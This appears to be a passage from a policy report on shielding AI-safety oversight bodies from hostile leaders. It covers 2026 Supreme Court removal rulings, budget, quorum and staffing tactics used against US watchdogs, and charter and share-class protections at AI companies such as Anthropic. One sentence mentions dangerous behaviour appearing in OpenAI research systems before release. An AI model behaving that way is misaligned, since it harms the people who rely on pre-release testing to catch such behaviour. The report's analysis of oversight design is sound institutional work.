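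The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone, and that the officials who help use the president's power, not their own. He concluded that the president must be free to dismiss them, because otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for what they do. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments and recognised a presidential power of removal. He treated the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive power.

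Roberts also argued that an agency protected from the president is still subject to politics, because it comes to depend more on Congress. Freeing a safety function from one leader likewise usually makes it more dependent on another person or body, which the founder should choose deliberately.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, dissented. She wrote that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment and gives Congress the power to create offices. Congress and presidents of both parties had set up protected commissions since 1887. Her practical argument matters more for design than the dispute over history. Without a for-cause rule, a president can defeat a party limit by dismissing everyone from the other party, can cut any term short, and could reduce a board to its chair. What happened at the FTC in 2025 supports the first two points. Roberts did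 not deny that presidents would gain this control, because in his view the Constitution requires it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress had given commissions wide powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to stay independent, and presidents now control those powers. A president would probably veto any bill to take the powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of each house to pass it. The difficulty of repealing a statute can therefore protect a hostile successor's control of an agency as well as the agency itself.

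### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. In August 2025 Bill Pulte, head of the federal housing finance regulator, had accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the central bank. She denied it. Trump announced her dismissal five days after Pulte published the accusation. It was the first attempt to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years.

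The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) bases the exception on history. In 1791, the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. The Second Bank of the United States followed in 1816, and the president appointed five of its 25 directors. Roberts, again writing for the majority, saw the Federal Reserve as their successor and concluded that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference.

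Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the principle behind the exception should stop at monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The exception offers little to the founder of a new safety function, which is unlikely to have a predecessor from the 1790s. Putting the function inside the Federal Reserve probably would not help either, because the Supreme Court noted that it was not approving any new regulatory powers for the bank that had little to do with monetary policy.

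The Second Bank's charter also had an expiry date, a weakness that removal protection could not fix. President Andrew Jackson could not dismiss most of the bank's directors, but in 1832 he vetoed the charter's renewal, and the bank's national role ended.

*Cook* is more useful as a guide to drafting a for-cause rule. The government argued that courts could not review the president's choice of cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough, and that no court could keep a governor in office while a case continued. Roberts rejected all three arguments because any one of them would have turned the protection into little more than employment at will. Under the ruling:

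- The cause must pass a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.
- The governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet this standard.
- A court may keep the governor in office during the lawsuit.

The power to keep an official in office made the biggest practical difference. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in 2025 lost their posts and are still in court over the consequences, while Cook has kept hers for more than fifteen months.

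Cook could still lose her post. The Court did not decide whether the allegations amount to cause, and it left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. In early October 2026 the White House set up an investigating committee, which Cook's lawyers called "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). The White House scheduled a hearing for 14 December, but Cook's lawyer said in November that Cook would not attend unless the panel changed. The lawyer objected to one member, Kevin Hassett, for having prejudged the case, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

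A right to a hearing offers much less protection if the leader who wants the dismissal picks the panel. A founder can specify in advance who will hear the case. For example, a company could define cause for dismissal in its safety head's contract and send disputes to an outside arbitrator.

### Which bodies have lost protection

Strictly, *Slaughter* covers only FTC commissioners. But dozens of commissions have similar protections against removal, and those protections are precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Sotomayor's list of agencies likely to be affected includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which all perform safety functions. It also includes the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals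 against dismissal. An appeals court had already ruled in December 2025 that the president could dismiss that board's members without cause, and the day after *Slaughter* the Supreme Court declined to review a former member's case, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

Some well-known commissions never had a written for-cause rule. Gorsuch pointed out that the statutes for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain none, although both had generally been independent in practice. That independence depended on presidents continuing to respect the custom.

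The Court did not decide whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection, or what happens to ordinary civil servants and "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head. In the ABA Journal, the Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad". The director of a testing office inside a department could well be an inferior officer, so a founder cannot yet know whether courts would uphold a for-cause rule for that post.

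Bodies that only investigate and report may have a better chance. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. An office that tests AI models and publishes the results, but has no power to give orders, could argue that it uses no executive power. That argument could easily fail, since Sotomayor thought even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was at risk. Even if it succeeds, each power the founder adds to make the office more effective would weaken its claim to protection.

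Congress can still write rules about how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring more than a bare majority. On a five-member commission with a limit of three from one party, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto. A president could dismiss the minority, but the remaining three could then do nothing. That is a strong lock if the leader needs the commission's approval, for example to license a reactor. It is a poor choice for a commission whose job is to order dangerous work to stop, because a hostile successor would be glad to see it paralysed. (Vacancies can disable a commission in other ways too.)

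### What central banks reveal about legal protection

Central banks are one of the best tests of whether legal independence holds in practice. Many countries have them, their statutes are easy to compare, and inflation gives a rough measure of results. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank laws in 72 countries. The scores covered the governor's term of office, who could dismiss the governor, who set monetary policy, what goals the law gave the bank, and how freely the government could borrow from it. They also measured how often governors actually changed between 1950 and 1989.

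Industrial countries whose central banks scored higher on legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, the scores had no clear relation to inflation, but inflation tended to be higher where governors changed more often. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors customarily resigned when the government changed, or even when a new finance minister arrived, and they lasted about a year on average.

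High inflation may cause a governor's dismissal as well as result from one. Still, the pattern fits Hanretty and Koop's later finding that respect for the rule of law mattered more than the statute's wording.

Even in a country with strong courts, a leader can influence a central bank without dismissing anyone. Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to record personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Contact alone doesn't prove pressure, so Drechsel based the analysis on a documented case, President Nixon's campaign to get the Fed chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise US prices by more than 8%. This estimate depends heavily on one unusual episode and may not apply to other presidents.

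The for-cause rule protected governors from dismissal throughout Nixon's presidency, but it did not limit phone calls and meetings. A designer could add a duty to log every contact between the leader and the safety function about a pending decision, and to publish the log after a fixed delay. Leaders would find ways around it, but private pressure would become riskier.

### Placing the function in the legislature

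*Slaughter* leaves Congress free to create independent agencies that help with its own work. The main existing model is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and reports to Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate confirms the choice.

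The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, but Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for listed causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The president can veto a joint resolution, so removal by that route normally requires the president and Congress to agree. If the post falls vacant and there is no deputy, an official whom the comptroller general has already designated takes over, so a president cannot install an acting head of their own choosing by delaying a nomination.

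The same arrangement that gives GAO this security also keeps it from issuing orders. In a 1985 budget law, Congress directed the comptroller general to determine spending cuts that the president had to carry out. The Supreme Court struck down this provision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO can demand records, investigate and publish, but it relies on others to act. A model-testing office in the same position could warn Congress that a system was dangerous, but it could not block the system's release.

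A legislature can also turn hostile. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and cut GAO's budget sharply around the same time. Presidents may also dispute whether an office belongs to Congress. Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that she has stayed in the post under a lower court's order, and that the Supreme Court declined to suspend the order but did not rule on the merits.

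### States, private bodies and international bodies

*Slaughter* concerns the US president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own officials. States can also make a for-cause rule less necessary by dividing appointments. Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency by ballot measure in 2020. The governor appoints two of its five board members, and the attorney general, a state Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Each can dismiss their own appointees at will, but none controls a majority. A company could divide appointments to a safety committee in the same way.

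A state body can regulate companies that do business in the state, but it generally cannot order a federal agency to stop using an AI system or demand to see classified work. Congress can also override state law, so a protection that is secure against a hostile governor may still be vulnerable to hostile federal leaders.

A private body is out of a president's reach but has only the powers that its members or clients grant it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. No president appoints its head, but it depends on the industry's money and cooperation. Similarly, if a hostile leader takes over a private evaluator's client, that leader can end the contract. Calling a body private also does not protect it once a statute gives it public powers. Congress set up the Public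 Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, as a private non-profit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of its members' protection from removal.

An international body answers to many governments, and none of them can dismiss its head alone, but a powerful government can gather the votes to do it. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the member states voted to dismiss him. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation, but he did not return to the post. International inspectors also need permission to enter a country, and a government can expel them or leave the treaty.

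A founder can split the function between two bodies to avoid losing all of it at once. An office in the executive branch could have the power to stop dangerous work, while an outside body, such as one that reports to the legislature, would have a legal right to the same test results and a duty to publish its own assessment. A hostile president could still take over the office, but would then have to explain why its conclusions differed from those of people the president could not dismiss.

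## Protecting the budget, the quorum and access to information

Splitting a safety function between two bodies achieves little if one has no money and the other has too few members to vote. A hostile successor can often cause both problems without changing the law that created either body. Congress and presidents have disabled several US watchdogs and advisory offices this way, usually by withholding something the body needed.

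### The Office of Technology Assessment

The statute that sets out the structure, duties and powers of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. But the office has done no work since 1995, because Congress stopped funding it. Its budget that year was $22 million, and its last appropriation was for closing it down, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*.

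Most US agencies depend on money that Congress votes every year. The office had a permanent mandate, but it still had to win its budget again each year. The new majority had promised to cut the legislature's own staff, and some critics complained that the office took too long to produce reports. Once the office had lost its funding, repealing its statute would have taken another vote and changed nothing in practice.

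The statute survives, so supporters need only an appropriation to reopen the office, but they have failed to get one for three decades. The House included $6 million for a restart in its spending bill for fiscal year 2020. The final compromise with the Senate gave the office nothing and the Government Accountability Office an extra $40 million, partly for science and technology staff, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. In April 2026, Representative Bill Foster was still arguing that Congress needed such advice, according to the advocacy group CSRL (2026).

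### Money that the director has to request

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to enforce consumer law against lenders, and tried to spare it from annual votes on its funding. By statute, the Federal Reserve pays the bureau the amount its director considers "reasonably necessary" for its work, up to a cap, from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which came to about $734 million in fiscal year 2022.

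Trade associations for payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. The associations wanted each house of Congress to keep the power to block funding by doing nothing. Thomas replied that the Constitution sets a time limit only on money for armies, and that the first Congress had funded the Post Office and the Customs Service without one. The founder of a US safety function can therefore use standing funding.

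The arrangement protected the bureau against a hostile Congress but still depended on the director to request money. In 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, the bureau's acting director. That October, Vought said the administration wanted to put the bureau "out" and would probably succeed within two or three months.

In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve's interest costs had recently exceeded its income, so on this reading the bureau had no funds to draw on, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal District Court Clarifies CFPB Injunction, Rejects OLC Funding Theory* (2025) explains.

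Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the theory on 30 December in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). She read "earnings" as everything the Federal Reserve takes in and called the new interpretation a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, as Fortune (2025) reported. Ten days later, Vought requested $145 million for one quarter while restating his disagreement, according to the National Law Review's *In a Retreat, CFPB Submits $145 Million Funding Request Following Court Order* (2026).

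Two more federal courts have since ruled the same way. In March 2026 a court in California held that the director must request funds and has no authority to decide whether the Federal Reserve has enough earnings, according to Orrick's *District court rules CFPB must continue requesting funding from the Fed* (2026). In September a court in Oregon ordered Vought's successor as acting director, Mark Paoletta, to request the necessary money, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026).

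The profits theory still has serious defenders. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that Jackson's reading creates a constitutional problem of its own. Congress could have avoided much of this dispute by writing "revenue" instead of "earnings".

The courts could not protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from Congress, which in 2025 lowered the bureau's funding cap to $445 million, 43% below its 2024 limit of $785.4 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026). Standing funding removes the annual vote, but Congress can still change the formula through an ordinary law.

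### Cutting the staff

In March 2025 Jackson had also issued an injunction that barred the bureau's leaders from stopping its work, carrying out mass layoffs or cancelling contracts wholesale. The administration had previously tried to cut up to 90% of employees, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). At the end of March 2026, the CFPB (2026) filed a revised plan in court that would keep 556 people.

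| Division | Posts authorised for 2025 | Staff in 2026 | Staff to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Consumer response and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
| Legal | 87 | 60 | 60 |
| Whole bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

Press reports called this a cut of about two-thirds, which is correct relative to the number of authorised posts, but it is a cut of 53% relative to the number of people employed in 2026. Supervision, the division that examines financial companies, would lose 78% of its staff, while the legal division would lose nobody.

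In June 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the layoffs proceed immediately and left Jackson to decide whether the new plan justified changing her injunction (Orrick, 2026). She has paused that question until 60 days after the Senate confirms a permanent director or until 3 January 2027, whichever comes first, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026). The nominee, Brian Johnson, was still waiting for a Senate vote in early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to confirm him in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

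A leader can also reduce staff without announcing layoffs. In June 2026 Vought told employees based outside the Washington area to agree by 14 July to work from the bureau's new headquarters or lose their jobs, Banking Dive reported.

By then the bureau had "largely been inoperable" since Trump's return, according to AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026). Court orders had kept money coming in and blocked the largest layoffs. But a judge can much more easily order a director to request money than to examine lenders thoroughly.

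### Boards without enough members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes, has five seats and needs a quorum of three for much of its work. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats among its four members, one of whom had already planned to leave. The remaining Republican, Beth Williams, could not open or close any project alone, though staff could continue work the board had already approved, according to The Record. The board had also spent several earlier years without a quorum, so a president may be able to disable it by leaving seats empty.

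Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Under the board's original 2004 statute, members would "serve at the pleasure of the President", according to *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*. Congress later dropped that wording but never explicitly barred removal without cause. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's structure and purpose implied such a bar, and overturned the dismissals.

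The D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's ruling in July because it thought the government would probably win. It expected any limit on removal to be clearly stated in the statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. LeBlanc and Felten pointed out that the dismissals left the board without a quorum. The D.C. Circuit (2025) answered that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about other boards and had still let the president keep their dismissed members out during the litigation. The Supreme Court's 2026 removal rulings have made LeBlanc and Felten's case even harder.

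The members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. President Biden set up the board in 2021 to investigate major cybersecurity incidents, and in January 2025 it was examining a Chinese hacking group's attacks on US telecommunications companies. On Trump's first day back in office, the acting homeland security secretary issued a memo ending all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing the "misuse of resources", according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025). TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* noted that the memo did not mention the review board by name. The memo dismissed the board's members without abolishing the board, which left nobody to complete the inquiry.

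In March 2025 the department announced it would abolish several committees, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. No statute guaranteed the review board's members a term, so they had much weaker grounds to sue than LeBlanc and Felten did.

### A service that many watchdogs shared

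In autumn 2025 the White House budget office, which Vought also ran, disrupted many inspectors general at once by withholding money from their shared council, which trains staff, supports whistleblower hotlines and hosts websites. The council had money in an account with no expiry date, according to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*. But an agency generally cannot spend money until the budget office releases it, a step called apportionment, and the office declined to release the council's funds for fiscal year 2026.

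The Trump administration halted funding for the federal watchdog council, which hosted the websites of 28 inspectors general. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* quotes a spokesperson as saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". Senator Maria Cantwell complained in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) that the National Science Foundation's inspector general had lost its dedicated site for whistleblowers. Each of the 28 offices still had its own mandate and budget.

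Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), had already asked Vought to reverse what his office called a "policy decision". In November the budget office released nearly $4.3 million, enough for the inspectors general hub to operate until 30 January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Pressure from senators in both parties probably helped, although the release came just after a long government shutdown ended.

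### Making money harder to withhold

Multi-year funding protects a body from the next annual budget vote, but not from a leader who controls the release of the money, as the council of inspectors general discovered. A leader can also undermine formula funding like the CFPB's by declining to request the money, disputing the definition of its source or persuading the legislature to lower the cap.

A better funding clause would require an institution outside the leader's control to transfer a fixed minimum on a set date, without anyone having to request or release it. A veto holder would have to consent to any reduction. Under such a rule, the Federal Reserve would have paid the CFPB in late 2025 without a request from Vought. A future legislature could still amend the rule, and a hostile director could leave the money unspent. The CFPB may keep unspent funds, but its director must take them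 into account in the next request, so a director who spent little could justify asking for less.

An endowment would free a body from annual budgets by funding it from investment income, but it is expensive. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, providing the $22 million that the Office of Technology Assessment received in 1995 would require a fund of $550 million. Markets can also fall, and a hostile leader could control the money by gaining control of the trustees. An endowed body that does poor work is harder to correct.

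### Keeping a quorum

A holdover rule lets members stay after their terms end until their successors take office. It stops a leader from emptying a board by refusing to nominate replacements, but it would not have helped the privacy board, which lost its quorum through dismissals. It can also benefit a hostile leader, who may leave a compliant member in place for years.

Acting members named in advance could automatically fill seats as soon as they become vacant. A president who can dismiss the members can probably dismiss their substitutes too, so this works best where somebody else appoints them. The rule should also set a firm end date for acting service. US law generally limits acting officials to 210 days but allows more time while a nomination is pending. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, one of Vought's subordinates at the budget office, to run the CFPB. HousingWire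 reported that critics said the nomination was a way to keep Vought in charge. Vought stayed until the following summer.

Setting different quorums for different decisions is safer than lowering the quorum for all of them, which would let one member loyal to the leadership clear a dangerous project alone. One member could be enough to continue an investigation, demand records or publish a warning, while closing an investigation or approving a risky activity would take three. The privacy board's quorum rule stopped Williams from taking either kind of action. A lone member who opposed the board's work could still refuse to use these single-member powers, so staff should have some of them too.

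The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, has already tried delegating to staff. It lost its quorum when Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, and a large backlog of cases built up, according to NOTUS. After regaining a quorum that December, the board authorised its regional directors to process charges and run union elections if it lost the quorum again, Proskauer reported. A later majority can withdraw that authority, so a founder should write it into the statute.

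### Protecting staff and access to records

A minimum staffing rule can fail even when the leader obeys it. If a statute had required the CFPB to employ at least 500 people, the 2026 plan would have complied while leaving 77 to supervise financial companies. The minimum should apply to the people who do the checking and count filled posts instead of authorised ones. A leader could still fill those posts with unqualified people or give them nothing to do. Requiring a set number of inspections each year would expose idleness, though it might encourage superficial inspections.

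A statutory right to records is of little use unless it can be enforced. The Government Accountability Office can sue for executive branch records, but in 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for the records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, ruling that the head of the office lacked standing. A founder can reduce the need for lawsuits by giving the safety function direct access to the systems where the records are kept. A hostile leader would then have to cut off existing access, which is more conspicuous than answering a request slowly.

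An even stronger rule would make something the leader wants depend on access to the records. If an activity may not proceed until the safety function confirms that it has received them, delay hurts the leader instead of the investigators.

### Reserved computing power and model access in a company

An AI company's safety team depends on money, staff, computing power and access to models before release, all of which the company's managers control.

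| Need | Promise that is easy to evade | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Money | "Adequate resources" | A minimum amount fixed for three years and paid automatically each quarter |
| Computing power | A percentage over several years | A share of each quarter's total capacity, assigned automatically |
| Models | Access "where appropriate" | Access from the first internal use, with a check before release |
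| Committee members | Management fills vacancies | Named substitutes take vacant seats at once |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power without defining the yearly share, and it did not keep the promise. A fixed number of chips would be clearer, but the team's share would shrink as the company grew. A safety team with 5,000 of a company's 100,000 chips has 5% of them, but only 1.25% if the company expands to 400,000. A guaranteed percentage would give the team more chips with growth, but fewer if the company sold or lost capacity. The rule could guarantee whichever amount is larger, and should count rented chips as well as owned ones.

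The company should also reserve a share of each type of chip for the safety team, since it could otherwise meet a numerical target with its oldest hardware. The scheduling software should assign this share without a manager's approval, and an automatic log should record what the team received. Other teams could borrow unused time, but the safety team would need to be able to take it back within a day because the need for tests rises sharply just before a release.

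The safety team should have access to a model from the time staff first use it internally, since dangerous behaviour can appear long before release, as it did in OpenAI's research systems in 2026. The team also needs records of what the model did when it used tools, and versions of the model without protective filters, because otherwise it may test only the filters.

A company could enforce this through its release software, which would block a model's deployment until the safety team had recorded, say, four weeks of full access. Management would need an override for urgent security fixes, and a hostile chief executive would be tempted to call an ordinary release an emergency. The software should therefore automatically report every use of the override to the directors, with the reason and the approver's name.

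The safety team should also avoid depending on shared services that management can switch off. It needs its own storage for results and its own reporting channel for staff. Closing its accounts should require agreement from two people outside the chief executive's reporting line. Keeping these systems separate costs money and creates more systems to secure against theft, so a small company may reasonably share most services and separate only the stored results and the reporting channel.

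## Writing the protection into a company's charter

Management can usually rewrite the internal rules that reserve money, computing power and model access for a safety team. A founder can protect some of those rules from management by putting them in the charter, the founding legal document a corporation files with its home state. The charter, also known as the certificate of incorporation, sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and how shareholders elect directors.

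### How a charter binds later managers

A charter outranks a company's bylaws, policies and board resolutions, and a court can strike down a decision that violates the charter. A new chief executive inherits the charter and cannot amend it alone.

In Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic and most large US companies, a charter amendment normally needs approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of the voting shares. Either group can therefore veto a change, but shareholders cannot start the process themselves. The charter can raise the shareholders' threshold to, say, 80%, and Delaware law then requires an 80% shareholder vote to remove that rule.

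The protection a charter gives depends on who holds the votes. A hostile successor who controls the board and most of the shares can amend an ordinary charter quickly, since shareholders in a private company can usually approve a change by signing a written consent. Companies also rewrite their charters for ordinary reasons. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 and adopted a new one for its stock market listing in November. Between the two, it needed shareholders to approve a special class of founders' shares, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

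A founder can get stronger protection by creating a separate class of shares. Cooley's *Description of Capital Stock* explains that Delaware law gives each class its own vote on certain charter amendments, such as one that changes the number of shares in the class or their par value. The class also votes separately on any amendment that would damage its special rights. If an independent body holds the whole class, nobody can remove those rights by amendment without its consent.

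A merger can bypass this protection by replacing the company's charter with another, and Delaware courts have held that the class vote on amendments doesn't automatically extend to mergers. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court let Avatex's preferred shareholders vote on a merger because their clause covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A drafter should copy those words and also cover reincorporation in another state.

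### Votes without profits

An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on the company's profits. A charter can separate the two, and many founders use this to keep control after selling most of the company. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

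The same device can serve a mission. A charter can create a single share that elects some of the directors but never pays a dividend, and give it to a trust. The trustees then gain nothing when a risky product raises the share price. They also lose nothing when an excess of caution ruins the company, which is one reason investors distrust the arrangement. (Some critics go further and argue that such guardians bring about the outcomes they exist to prevent.)

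A special share of this kind protects the election of directors, but directors chosen by the trust may still vote to close a safety team. A founder who wants to protect the team itself can add a charter clause that requires the company to maintain a safety office and prevents it from abolishing the office or dismissing its head without the trust's consent. The clause should also set the office's minimum budget and guarantee its access to models, but leave technical thresholds to documents that are easier to update.

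### What public benefit status adds

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

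The status mainly protects directors who want to put safety ahead of revenue, because it makes a shareholder lawsuit over that choice harder to win. It does very little to force reluctant directors to do the same. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the company's reason for wanting something more, explaining that the form makes it legal for directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance.

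The purpose is also easy to satisfy on paper. Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's charter and found that the 2021 version contained the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. A leader could use either phrase to justify releasing a model or withholding it. A hostile successor would probably leave the wording alone and claim to be following it.

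Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to their shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to do so annually. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company writes the assessment itself, so under a hostile chief executive the report's value would depend heavily on whether the trustees were willing to contradict that assessment in their few pages.

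Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. When the state created the form in 2013, a company needed a two-thirds vote of its shareholders to give it up. The legislature removed that requirement in 2020, hoping to make the form more attractive. Under the ordinary rule that now applies, the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it. A founder can restore the two-thirds vote, or set a higher one, by writing it into the charter.

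Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the public benefit corporation, and had ended that status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. CNBC reported xAI's change in August 2025, more than a year later. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but a voting threshold offers little protection in either state when the person who wants the change controls the votes. A simple clause could prevent the delay in public disclosure by requiring the company to announce a proposed change some months before the vote.

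### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has built the most elaborate structure of this kind at an AI company. It went public in November 2026 and reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its charter now provides for five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
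| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class T and Class F percentages apply to different elections, so they can't be added together. The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects three directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust takes no part in that vote but elects the other four directors through rights it has held since February 2026.

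The Founder LLC, a limited liability company that belongs to seven co-founders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish), holds Class F, the newest element. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Anthropic justified the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in an early copy of the filing that Reuters saw and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprinted. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, and Class F lets them do so without losing control.

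The structure keeps Anthropic's largest backers out of most votes. After the offering, Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all or mostly in Class N. But a charter governs only votes, and these companies also have contracts with Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from documents filed with the prospectus, that Google had promised another $10 billion that Anthropic can draw only under certain conditions, and that the agreements tie some of Google's money to revenue targets. Anthropic also has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner notes that the fact that such rights exist doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Even so, a trustee who wanted to delay a model would have to consider that Anthropic's bills would still come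 due.

### Counting the votes

How much the founders can do depends on how many of them remain and whether they agree.

| Situation | Who decides the general vote | Directors it elects | Directors the Trust elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders united | The founders, by 50.1% to 49.9% at worst | 3 | 4 |
| Founders split | Class A shareholders | 3 | 4 |
| Founders gone | Class A shareholders | 3 | 4 |

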